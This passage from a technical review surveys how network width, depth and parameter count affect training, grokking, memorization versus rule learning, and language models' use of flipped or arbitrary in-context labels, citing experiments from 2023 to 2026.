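Differences between widths grew during training on the harder tasks. Narrow networks followed the wide ones at first and then fell behind, and wider networks stayed together for longer. After two passes through ImageNet or one through Wikitext-103, the loss closely followed

loss = C × N^(−β) + D

where *N* is the width and *C*, β and *D* are constants fitted to each task.

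Vyas and colleagues separated two causes of narrow networks' worse performance. One is that a narrow network's predictions depend more on its random starting weights. Averaging the predictions of many narrow networks removes this effect, but the average still did worse than one wide network. In a simple model of this remaining gap, networks of different widths learned at similar speeds overall, but in narrow networks more of the task depended on patterns they learned slowly.

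Repeating the training data weakened the agreement between networks of different widths. When half the image labels were wrong, some groups of narrow networks did better on test images than groups of wider ones. The sparse parity experiments with fixed training sets also repeated their data, so the consistency that Vyas and colleagues found with mostly fresh examples may not apply to those experiments.

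The theory has similar gaps. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), the equations for training under μP do not depend on width for a two-layer linear network trained on one example. For general networks, only the largest terms are known to be independent of width, and the smaller ones can build up over long training. There is still no general proof that the best learning rate stays the same as width changes. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that μP helps mainly early in training, and that weight decay needs adjusting for the benefit to last longer.

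### Scaling rules for depth

Depth needs its own correction. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) builds on an earlier result that the largest suitable learning rate falls as

L^(−3/2)

where *L* is the number of layers. Four times as many layers would then call for a learning rate eight times smaller. The exponent depends on the architecture and on how the network combines its layers. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) extends the infinite-width analysis to networks of unlimited depth.

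A newer rule called CompleteP covers width and depth together. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) lists its three aims as stable values at the start, stable changes to the features, and no lazy training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives a transformer recipe that adjusts the learning rate, starting weights, weight decay and size of each layer's contribution. Comparing depths without adjusting these settings may therefore mix the effect of extra computing steps with that of a change in how much each layer learns.

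## Memorizing the training cases or learning the rule

A network trained on part of an addition table can get every training example right either by storing the answers one by one or by computing the sums. Addition modulo 113, for instance, has 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and storing the answers for 3,000 of them is little help with the other 9,769.

In grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new inputs, a network first memorizes the training answers and later learns the rule. Size affects which solution the network reaches first and which one it keeps.

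### What each solution costs

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking by the size of the weights each solution needs. Their account relies on weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

Even after a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its prediction loss by giving the correct answers higher scores. This takes larger weights, which increase the penalty on weight size. Training therefore shifts towards the solution that gives correct answers the highest scores for a given size of weights. Varma and colleagues call this the more efficient solution.

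On this account, grokking occurs when three conditions hold: only the rule works on new inputs, the rule is more efficient than the stored answers, and the network learns the rule more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation where two fixed lookup tables stood in for the two solutions, and training adjusted only how much each contributed. With all three conditions, the simulation showed grokking. When they made the rule less efficient, performance on new inputs never improved. When they made both solutions equally fast to learn, performance improved without a delay.

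The number of training examples affects whether memorizing or learning the rule is more efficient. A rule needs the same amount of weight for 1,000 examples as for 5,000, but each memorized answer adds more. Below some critical number of examples, memorizing needs less weight than the rule. Experiments confirmed two predictions that follow from this. Networks that had already grokked went back to memorizing when training continued on a much smaller set. Near the critical number, some networks ended up between memorizing and fully learning the rule, including one with 83 percent accuracy on new inputs. The first result is especially good evidence because it shows that a network can lose a rule it has already learned.

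### How width can favour either solution

Extra width can reduce the resources either solution needs. The amounts below are made up, for two tasks where both solutions fit the training data equally well.

| Task | Narrow network: storing | Narrow network: rule | Wide network: storing | Wide network: rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Widening the network favors learning the rule on task A but memorizing the training cases on task B. Knowing that a larger network has more capacity is therefore not enough to predict what it will learn.

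Modular addition behaves like task A. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on 2,000 to 4,000 sums modulo 113, with 11 seeds per setting. They varied the embedding width, which they call hidden size. All the networks with widths from 32 to 64 quickly memorized their training sums. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 training sums to become nearly perfect on new ones, and a network of width 32 needed about 4,000. Wider networks may be able to compute the rule with smaller weights, because more neurons help the unwanted terms in modular addition cancel, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

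Wider networks could also store more. When Huang and colleagues gave the sums random answers, so that there was no rule to learn, the number a network could memorize rose with width. These two effects together produced four outcomes:

| Width | Training sums | What the network did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 3,000 | Stored some of the sums, then learned part of the rule |
| 32 | 2,600 | Stored all the sums and never learned the rule |
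| 32 | 3,000 | Stored all the sums, then became partly accurate on new ones |
| 64 | 3,000 | Stored all the sums, then became nearly perfect on new ones |

A network can therefore get worse at new sums as it gets wider, and then better again, a pattern called double descent. With 2,600 training sums, accuracy on new ones first rose with width, fell to zero at widths from 24 to 40, and then partly recovered. The narrowest networks can't memorize all the training sums, so they have to learn some of the rule to reduce their training loss. Those in the middle can memorize them all, and 2,600 sums are too few to make the rule more efficient than memorizing. With 4,000 or more sums, the dip disappeared. Huang and colleagues judged which solution a network had learned by its accuracy on new sums and didn't examine its internal computations.

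### Which solution a network reaches first

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long each solution takes to learn. They trained two-layer transformers with one head on half of all the division problems modulo a prime number *p*, and varied the embedding width from 10 to 1,000. To time memorizing separately, they trained the same networks on random labels containing the same amount of information. Each setting had ten seeds. Two formulas fitted the average times, measured in epochs (passes through the training data):

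epochs to generalize = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

epochs to memorize = 2.94 × e^(15.5 f)

Here *P* is the parameter count, and *f* is the information in the training set divided by the most the network can store. For *p* = 113, the formulas give approximately these times:

| Embedding width | Parameters | Epochs to generalize | Epochs to memorize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 146,000 | 175 | 1,000 |
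| 96 | 317,000 | 74 | 43 |
| 128 | 554,000 | 40 | 14 |
| 256 | 2.2 million | 9 | 4 |

Larger networks memorize the training cases and learn the rule sooner, but as network size increases, the time to memorize at first falls much faster. Doubling the parameter count cuts the time to generalize by slightly more than half. If doubling also lowers *f* from 0.3 to 0.15, it cuts the time to memorize to about a tenth. Smaller networks therefore learn the rule without a delay, while larger ones memorize first and then grok.

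The point where the two times cross predicts the start of grokking only roughly. Networks began to grok consistently at a size about a third below the measured crossing point. At *p* = 113 and width 64, the networks from all ten seeds fitted the training problems before they did well on new ones, although the formulas predict the opposite order. The shortest of these delays was only three epochs, which is weak evidence that the network had memorized the answers first.

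The formulas also predicted that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168, because the larger training sets take so long to memorize. In Song and Ye's experiments, some network sizes grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

This result is about width. The depth experiments were inconclusive because they produced only two usable comparisons. When Song and Ye changed the learning rate or weight decay, the link between the crossing point and grokking held, but the gap between prediction and observation changed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that weight decay has the most influence on whether and when grokking occurs, and that many apparent differences between architectures come from training settings.

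Capacity alone doesn't explain whether a network memorizes before it generalizes. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that language models memorize until they reach capacity and only then begin to generalize. But some of Song and Ye's small networks generalized immediately even though they had room to store the whole training set, because learning the rule was faster than memorizing.

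### How much a network can store

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, measured storage directly. They trained transformers on random facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, in the form "Paris, capital of, France". For each number of facts *N*, from 45 to 49,920, they searched for the narrowest one-layer network that could learn every fact. The best-fitting formula was

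embedding width = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Once the number of facts *N* is large, doubling it takes only about two more units of width, so capacity grows exponentially with width. A width of about 20 is enough for 50,000 facts.

This growth depends on how the researchers encoded the facts. Every subject and object had its own vector in the embedding table, so the table grew with the number of facts. At 49,920 facts, the table held 99 percent of the network's weights. Counting all the weights, the networks stored just over 2 bits per weight at every size from 1,560 facts up. In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of subjects from 9,216 to 144, giving each subject more relations. The minimum width rose from 6 to about 46. So adding two units of width won't necessarily double the number of facts a network with a fixed vocabulary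 can store.

Depth helped less. At a fixed width of 8, the number of facts a network could store grew more slowly than the number of layers. Under one of the two formulas that fit the data, doubling the layers increased storage by about 57 percent. The deeper networks needed most of the allowed training time, so longer training might have improved their results.

Basareh and colleagues also tested facts that followed a rule. In one set, every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so each fact implied another. In a second set, some facts followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, carefully tuned networks needed less width for these sets than for random facts, so they were apparently using the rules. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per update. Poor tuning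 can therefore make a network seem to need more storage than it does and keep it from benefiting from a rule.

### When learning part of a rule helps with memorizing

Networks don't always finish memorizing before they start to learn the rule. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, studied this with Needleman–Wunsch, a method for aligning two sequences, such as strings of DNA letters. The network receives two strings of five letters and writes out a 6 × 6 table of scores. Each score inside the table is the largest of three values:

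- the score diagonally up and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't
- the score above, minus 5
- the score to the left, minus 5

For example, if both strings begin with A, the first inner score is the largest of 0 + 5, −5 − 5 and −5 − 5, which is 5. An answer counts as correct only if the whole table is right.

The researchers trained networks with three to six layers on 200 to 100,000 of about a million possible string pairs, using five seeds per setting. At every depth, networks trained on medium-sized sets needed the fewest updates to reach high accuracy on new pairs. Those trained on larger sets needed more updates but fewer passes through the data.

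In a test of what the networks were memorizing, each answer included four extra random bits. The alignment rule can't predict these bits, so a network has to store them. With small training sets, the networks learned the tables and the random bits at similar speeds and did badly on new pairs, so they were probably storing the tables too. With larger sets, they learned the long tables before the four bits, which suggests that the rule was helping them fit the training examples. Around the point where the networks began to generalize, adding examples even made the networks fit the whole training set sooner.

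Very large training sets may have slowed learning for two reasons. First, the random bits took longer to memorize when there were more examples, and the same may be true of any part of a table the network hasn't yet learned to compute. Second, small samples can contain accidental patterns that help the network learn. To test the second reason, So and colleagues used a simpler task, in which each cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. On average, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the result, but in a small sample it helps slightly by chance. When they removed such patterns from the first step in a set of 2,000 examples, networks took longer to fit it. They haven't measured similar patterns in the alignment task.

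All the networks in this study learned fastest with a medium-sized training set, but the best size shifted between them. The study can't isolate the effect of depth on that shift, because width and the number of heads increased with depth. The embedding width was 64 times the number of layers, the hidden-layer width was 256 times that number, and each network had as many heads as layers. Going from three layers to six therefore doubled both widths and gave the network about eight times as many weights, not counting embeddings.

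### Memorizing whole tasks

A network can also memorize tasks instead of single examples. In the earlier regression experiments, every prompt had new coefficients, so the three estimators were all general methods. If each training prompt uses one of 16 sets of coefficients, a network can instead work out which of the 16 applies. The number of different tasks in training is called task diversity.

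*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied three families of tasks. In the first, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. In the second, it does linear regression with noise. In the third, it sees noisy items with labels and gives the label for one of them.

They compared each network with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor knows the training tasks and works out how likely each one is, given the input. The generalizing predictor assumes the task could be any from the wider distribution that the training tasks came from. Suppose training used only two urns, one with 80 percent red balls and one with 20 percent. The two predictors then give these chances that the next ball is red:

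| Balls drawn so far | Generalizing predictor | Memorizing predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 red, 1 blue | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 0.60 | 0.80 |

If the balls come from the first training urn, the memorizing predictor gets close to the true 80 percent after only four draws. The second row probably comes from a new urn with about 60 percent red balls. The memorizing predictor gets this percentage wrong however many balls it sees.

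The networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when there were few training tasks and like the generalizing one when there were many. With an intermediate number, they generalized first and memorized later, the opposite order to grokking. This is because the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss here, so longer training favours it, whereas in modular addition both solutions fit the training data.

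Wurgaft and colleagues describe the trade-off between loss and complexity with the formula

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK^β

Here *N* is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is. The last term, ΔK^β, is the difference between the predictors' complexities, each raised to the power β, multiplied by a constant. A predictor's complexity is estimated as the compressed size of its code and data. The memorizing predictor has to list every training task, so its complexity grows with task diversity.

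The network's output is a mixture of the two predictors, and the memorizing predictor's share is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). If η is 2, that share is 88 percent. The researchers fitted γ, α and β to some of the training runs and used the fitted values to predict the networks' outputs in the other runs very accurately.

Networks with wider hidden layers in their MLP blocks kept memorizing at higher task diversity. In the formula, β fell exponentially with width, so the penalty for complexity was smaller in wider networks. This is like task B in the made-up table. But β was fitted to the networks' behaviour, so its fall describes the change without explaining it. The method also compares only outputs, so it doesn't show how the networks computed them.

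### Two limits on memorizing tasks

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside networks that faced a similar choice. The training sequences came from a set of ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had its own probabilities for moving between states. The networks used four strategies: memorizing or generalizing, each based on either how often single states occurred or how often one state followed another.

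The researchers used ablation to trace the connections behind each strategy. The general method based on pairs used an induction head. The corresponding memorizing method averaged information about pairs into one vector that identified the chain, and the last MLP block used this vector to retrieve the chain's probabilities. When the researchers patched in the vector from a different chain's sequence, the network made predictions for that chain. This is strong evidence that the network used the vector to retrieve memorized chains.

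The number of chains in training determined what happened:

| Training chains | What the network learned |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorized the chains without learning the general method based on pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learned the general method first, then memorized the chains |
| More than about 7,000 | Learned the general method and, by extrapolation, would keep it |

The first limit depends on how quickly the network memorizes and how quickly it learns the general method. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning of the general method without changing the architecture, the limit roughly doubled. When they made memorizing faster by giving the network each chain's identity, the limit rose tenfold.

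The second limit seems to depend on capacity. All the full transformers in this study had two layers and an embedding width of 64, so the evidence on size comes from a simplified model of the memorizing circuit. In that model, the number of chains at which memorizing stopped being worthwhile grew roughly exponentially with the length of the identifying vector, up to a length of about 100. Removing one hidden layer from the final MLP block cut this number to a tenth. A larger transformer should therefore be able to memorize more chains, which fits what Wurgaft and colleagues found when they widened their networks.

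*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reports a similar result in a mathematical model of documents on a limited number of topics. When there are enough topics, training finds the general solution first and later replaces it with one specialized for the training topics. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics.

### When size favours the rule

Whether a larger network ends up with the rule depends mainly on whether memorizing gives it a lower training loss. In modular addition, memorizing has no such advantage, so the outcome depends on which solution needs smaller weights, and larger networks need fewer examples to learn the rule. When the number of training tasks is limited, memorizing them does lower the loss, and a larger network can keep memorizing at a task diversity where a smaller one would generalize. This difference is clearer after long training,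 because a larger network may learn a general solution first and memorize later.

A larger network can learn the rule in fewer epochs than a smaller one and still memorize the training cases first, as in Song and Ye's experiments. A researcher who stops training early might conclude that larger networks only memorize.

The size a network needs to learn a rule can also depend on what else is in the training data. Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 modular additions with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions that had random answers, which the networks had to memorize. Accuracy on new additions stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times the size needed when training on addition alone. The number of subtractions made little difference. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024, so the result doesn't separate the effects of depth and width. The researchers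 reported the best of three runs. Giving the two tasks separate weights lowered the size needed, which suggests that the tasks were competing for the same capacity. Huang and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in large language models, which have to store many facts while they learn general skills.

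## Flipped labels: how language models of different size use examples

A language model can use labelled examples in its prompt in two ways. It can use them only to identify the task and then answer from associations it learned in training, or it can infer from them which inputs go with which labels. Both methods give the same answers with ordinary examples, so researchers change the labels to make the answers differ, much as strings like `))((` distinguish the counting rule from the nesting rule.

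### Three versions of one prompt

Suppose a prompt lists film reviews, each followed by a label, and ends with a review for the model to label. The table shows two examples and the final review under three labelling schemes. The last row gives the answer that fits the examples.

| Review | Normal labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A warm and funny film | positive | negative | foo |
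| Two hours of tedium | negative | positive | bar |
| I laughed from start to finish | positive | negative | foo |

A model's semantic prior is what it already associates with a label word such as "positive". The prior agrees with the examples when the labels are normal and contradicts them when the labels are flipped. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", the prior doesn't help, so the model has to learn what they mean from the examples.

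Researchers usually flip only the labels in the examples and still score the model's answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the flipped labels therefore keeps its normal accuracy, and one that guesses at random between two equally common labels scores about 50 percent. A model scores well below 50 percent only if it systematically gives the reversed answer, which means the examples have overridden the prior.

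Even a model that follows the flipped labels perfectly rarely scores zero. If it misclassifies 20 of 100 reviews and then reverses every answer, those 20 become right and the other 80 become wrong. A model with 80 percent accuracy on normal labels can therefore fall only to 20 percent.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran both tests on five families of language models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex) and two from Google (PaLM and Flan-PaLM). Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. The seven tasks included judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt normally had 16 examples per class, and each dataset had 100 test items. With so few items, chance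 can easily move a single dataset's accuracy by five points, so the averages over datasets are more reliable.

In the flipped-label test, Wei and colleagues left out the one task with six classes and flipped a growing share of the labels in the others. Small models' accuracy changed little and often stayed at or above 50 percent even when every label was wrong. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, which is about 84 percent of the drop to 9.7 percent that a perfect reversal would have produced. The lowest accuracy for any PaLM model was 31 percent, and no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that overriding the prior is an emergent ability, one that appears only in large enough models.

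Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" also hurt small models more than large ones. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance with 8 or 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. On the hate speech task, most of PaLM's improvement came between 8 and 62 billion parameters. Extra examples helped large models more than small ones.

Nearly every model did better with unrelated labels than with flipped ones. For the InstructGPT model text-curie-001, the difference on film reviews reached 74 points. A model that can learn labels from examples may therefore still fail to apply them when they contradict a strong prior.

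Small models could sometimes use unrelated labels too. The smallest InstructGPT model labelled 80 percent of film reviews correctly using "foo" and "bar". When the examples came from one collection of reviews and the test items from another, its accuracy fell to 54 or 44 percent, while the two largest models tested stayed at 90 percent or more. The small model seems to have learned something narrower from the examples.

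Even with unrelated labels, models can still use prior knowledge of the words in the reviews. When Wei and colleagues also replaced every input word with a different word chosen at random from the prompt, even the largest models fell to chance accuracy on almost every task. Learning labels from examples therefore depends heavily on prior knowledge of the inputs.

### How much of the difference comes from size

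The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, has 175 billion parameters, but Wei and colleagues grouped it with the "small" models because its accuracy never fell below chance. This makes the argument partly circular, since a large model that fails the test can't count against the claim about size. With normal labels, davinci also scored only at chance on two of the tasks. The test is uninformative on those tasks because reversing answers that are right half the time leaves accuracy at 50 percent.

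The sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models weren't public, so Wei and colleagues assumed that they had listed each family's models from smallest to largest. If text-davinci-002 was about as large as davinci, as its name suggests, the contrast between them must come from training. Successive models in these families may also have differed in their training data and tuning.

PaLM provides the best comparison, because its three models had the same training data and procedure. The trend held there too, but less strongly than in InstructGPT. The larger PaLM models are both deeper and wider, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters. The larger models also predict text better, and Wei and colleagues didn't compare models at equal prediction error, whereas Petty and colleagues did in their study of depth.

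The effect also depends on the task. When models had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, flipping the labels lowered the accuracy of every model, including the smallest, and Wei and colleagues don't know why.

In another test, the model was given lists of numbers and had to decide whether a weighted sum of the numbers in each list exceeded a hidden threshold. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points and the smaller ones by at most 9. The three PaLM models were given lists of at most eight numbers. All three could do the task, and size made little difference. Wei and colleagues concluded that something other than parameter count must explain the improvement in Codex.

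### Recognizing a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls the two ways of using examples "task recognition" and "task learning". In task recognition, the examples show only what kind of inputs and labels to expect, so shuffling the labels wouldn't change the answer. In task learning, it matters which label goes with which input, and the model can learn a mapping it never saw in training. The regression networks had to do task learning, because the regression coefficients changed with every prompt.

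To measure each ability separately, Pan and colleagues used three kinds of prompts on 16 datasets:

- Normal prompts had correct labels, so both abilities could help.
- Random prompts used the usual label words but assigned them at random, leaving only task recognition.
- Abstract prompts used numbers, letters or symbols as labels and gave no instructions, leaving only task learning. The assignment of labels to classes changed with every test item.

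The experiments used GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy was about the same regardless of model size or number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from additional examples, while larger models' accuracy rose steeply with both size and the number of examples. This pattern was clearer for judging sentiment than for the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

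These results suggest that small models mostly recognize tasks and that larger ones also learn from how the examples pair inputs with labels. However, the results for random labels could be flat because two changes offset each other. A short list of random labels contains accidental patterns, and a model that learns from examples will learn some of them. Larger models could recognize tasks better but also be harmed more by these patterns.

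The two 2023 studies disagree about davinci. Pan and colleagues found that, with 16 examples, it did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks it lost more accuracy than any other GPT-3 model when "foo" and "bar" replaced the normal labels. Size can't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested the same model. They used different datasets, prompts and labels, and Pan and colleagues report that numbers and letters worked better than symbols such as "@". So the parameter count at which task learning seems to begin depends partly on the test.

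The two abilities may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both during training and found that they competed. In-context learning tended to be worse when the competition was stronger. The combined predictions of two small models outperformed a model with more than twice the parameters.

### Why larger models might react more to wrong labels

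In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation by studying two models simple enough to solve exactly. In both, a small network uses only the most important features of the input, while a larger one uses more features, including some that contribute mostly noise.

The first model is a single layer of linear attention that performs in-context regression. Its size is the rank *r* of the matrix that compares the inputs, which limits how many input directions the layer can use. A low rank corresponds to a narrow attention width. The best layer of rank *r* uses only the *r* directions in which the inputs vary most.

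Suppose the correct answer depends only on directions that even the smaller layer keeps. If the layer trained on long prompts, its average squared error on a prompt with *M* examples is approximately

error ≈ ((r + 1) × S + r × σ²) / M

Here *S* is the variance of the correct answers and σ² is the variance of random noise in the labels. With 16 examples and *S* = 1, the formula gives:

| Noise in the labels | Layer using 2 directions | Layer using 8 directions |
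| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| σ² = 1 | 0.31 | 1.06 |

The noise adds four times as much error to the larger layer as to the smaller one. But if the answer also depends on directions the smaller layer doesn't use, it can never predict that part of the answer, and the larger layer does better once the prompt has enough examples.

In the second model, the label is the parity of two hidden features, and the relevant pair changes from prompt to prompt. Size here means the number of attention heads. In an example where two of eight features are especially important, the smaller network has four heads and concentrates on those two features, while the larger one has eight heads and covers all eight. Both predict correctly without noise, but the mean squared noise affecting the smaller network is half that affecting the larger one.

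This explains why random errors in some of the labels might reduce a larger model's accuracy more. It doesn't explain the result with every label flipped, because a complete flip is a consistent rule, not noise. In the regression model, reversing the sign of every label exactly reverses the prediction, whatever the rank. In the parity model, the best networks of both sizes make the same prediction whether or not all the labels are reversed. So neither model follows a complete flip more readily when it is larger, and neither has a semantic prior to override.

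Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five tasks, with 16 examples per prompt. They used 1,000 test prompts per task and repeated each test with five random seeds, so their results are less noisy than those of Wei and colleagues. As the share of flipped labels rose, the small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and rarely fell below chance, while the large models' accuracy dropped much further. Both the original models and the versions tuned for chat showed this pattern.

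Shi and colleagues treat flipped labels as noise, so the larger models' drop in accuracy makes them seem less robust, while Wei and colleagues treat the same drop as a sign of an ability to learn. Which description fits depends on whether the prompt's writer flipped the labels deliberately or by mistake.

### Changing the behaviour at a fixed size

Further training can change how a model uses examples without changing its size. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM models on prompts that had no instructions and used arbitrary symbols as labels. The models couldn't recognize the right label from its meaning, so they had to learn the labels from the examples. The prompts came from 22 datasets and used about 30,000 symbols. This training, called symbol tuning, lasted 4,000 steps for the smaller models and 1,000 for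 the largest.

The researchers then tested the models on 11 new tasks, with four examples per class. The table shows average accuracy on prompts that included instructions. Random guessing would score 42.4 percent.

| Parameters | Normal labels, before | Normal labels, after | Unrelated labels, before | Unrelated labels, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 63.9% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 58.2% |
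| 62 billion | 74.3% | 75.5% | 57.0% | 71.4% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% | 84.4% | 70.7% | 80.0% |

With unrelated labels, tuning raised the smallest model's accuracy from chance to slightly above that of the untuned 62-billion-parameter model, which is nearly eight times as large. The tuned 62-billion model also did slightly better than the untuned 540-billion one. However, tuning lowered the smallest model's accuracy on normal labels, perhaps by weakening its prior knowledge. Larger models still scored higher after tuning.

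Symbol tuning also made the models follow flipped labels more often, although none of the tuning prompts contained any. In this test, the researchers flipped the labels in both the examples and the answer key, so a high score means that the model followed the examples. Scores rose by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points in the three models, from smallest to largest. They were far below chance before tuning and about at chance, on average, afterwards. Symbol tuning thus weakened the prior a great deal, but on most tasks the models didn't clearly favor the examples over it. On average, the tuned models followed flipped labels at least as well as the original PaLM models did before instruction tuning.

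Instruction tuning improved PaLM's ability to learn from examples, but it strengthened the model's prior more. With unrelated labels, the 8-billion Flan-PaLM model scored 9.6 points higher than the PaLM model of the same size and came close to the 62-billion PaLM model. With flipped labels, Wei and colleagues found that every Flan-PaLM model followed the examples less than its PaLM counterpart did. Instruction-tuned models can still reverse their answers, though, as text-davinci-002 did.

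Models can also learn a flipped task by training on it directly. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a test in which the model had to answer "No" when the correct answer was "Yes", and vice versa. The model did very badly with prompting alone and much better after training on the task, especially when the training prompts contained examples.

### Can small models follow flipped labels?

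Krishna Kumar (2025) argues in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that small models can't learn flipped labels from examples in the prompt. He tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight examples per prompt. His main measure, the semantic override rate, was exactly zero for every model and task.

The override rate is always zero because of how it is defined. It counts answers that match both the true label and the label implied by the flipped examples, but flipping makes these two labels different for every item. Even a model that reversed every label would score zero.

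The accuracy figures in the same study support a different conclusion. On film reviews, the original Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters was 90.5 percent accurate without any examples. Its accuracy fell to 66.4 percent with four flipped examples and 37.4 percent with eight. By the usual standard, the examples had overridden the prior on many reviews. Accuracy was still falling steeply at eight examples, so more might have lowered it further. Wei and colleagues gave four times as many for tasks with two classes.

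The table compares five of the models on two tasks, with eight examples in each prompt. "Tuned" means tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Film reviews, correct examples | Film reviews, flipped examples | Hate speech, correct examples | Hate speech, flipped examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% | 73.0% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion, tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 69.1% | 57.3% |
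| Gemma 3, 12 billion, tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 75.1% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, original | 91.9% | 37.4% | 75.2% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% |

The hate speech results need more caution because the original Llama model was only 40.5 percent accurate on this task without any examples. A score below 50 percent therefore doesn't by itself show that flipped examples reversed its answers. The 40-point accuracy gap between correct and flipped examples is better evidence that the model used the labels.

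The three Gemma models show no steady trend with size. On both tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the flipped examples least. The two Llama models are the same size, but the tuned one followed flipped examples less, just as Flan-PaLM followed them less than PaLM. Krishna Kumar's prompts began with an instruction to classify each text by its real content, which the flipped examples contradicted. The 2023 prompts had no such instruction, so his test may understate how readily these models follow flipped labels.

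Other studies have also found that small models can learn flipped labels in some conditions. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares transformers with state-space models, which carry a running state forward from token to token, and with mixtures of the two. All of them, including models with about 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on the classification tasks tested.

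Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that models could follow flipped labels significantly better than chance. But the labels' original meanings still had an effect, even in the longest prompts the models could take. Models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones but more slowly than normal ones, as one would expect if knowing the original meanings helps with normal labels and hinders with flipped ones.

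The number of examples a model needs also depends on the task. In an experiment in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model needed many more examples to flip the labels of financial news than to adopt a persona. A model that seems unable to do a task in a test with few examples may therefore just need more of them.

### Copying labels without learning a mapping

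A model can also score below 50 percent by copying the label used in its examples. Ming Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on prompts in which all eight examples had the same label and the test item belonged to the other class. For instance, all eight might be labeled "cat" when the test item described a dog. Every model's accuracy was 12 percent or less, compared with 51 to 86 percent when both labels appeared equally often.

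These small models didn't ignore the labels. But a model can fail this test by repeating the only label it has seen, without learning how labels relate to inputs. The ordinary flipped-label test is harder to fail this way when its examples include both labels, because a model that always repeated one label would score about 50 percent on a balanced test set.

Liu also gave models examples labeled with a mix of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those five labels and less than 0.2 percent on the correct word, "dog". They seem to have treated the labels in the examples as the list of permitted answers. Learning which labels are available is thus separate from learning which input gets which label, and even the smallest models can do the first.

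Size had little effect on this failure. Accuracy was zero both in a model with 1 billion parameters and in Qwen3 with 8 billion. Accuracy fell further in the larger model only because it had been higher with balanced labels. In Qwen3, accuracy was zero when all eight examples had the misleading label, but 42 percent when one of the eight had the other label.

### A gradual shift in one model family

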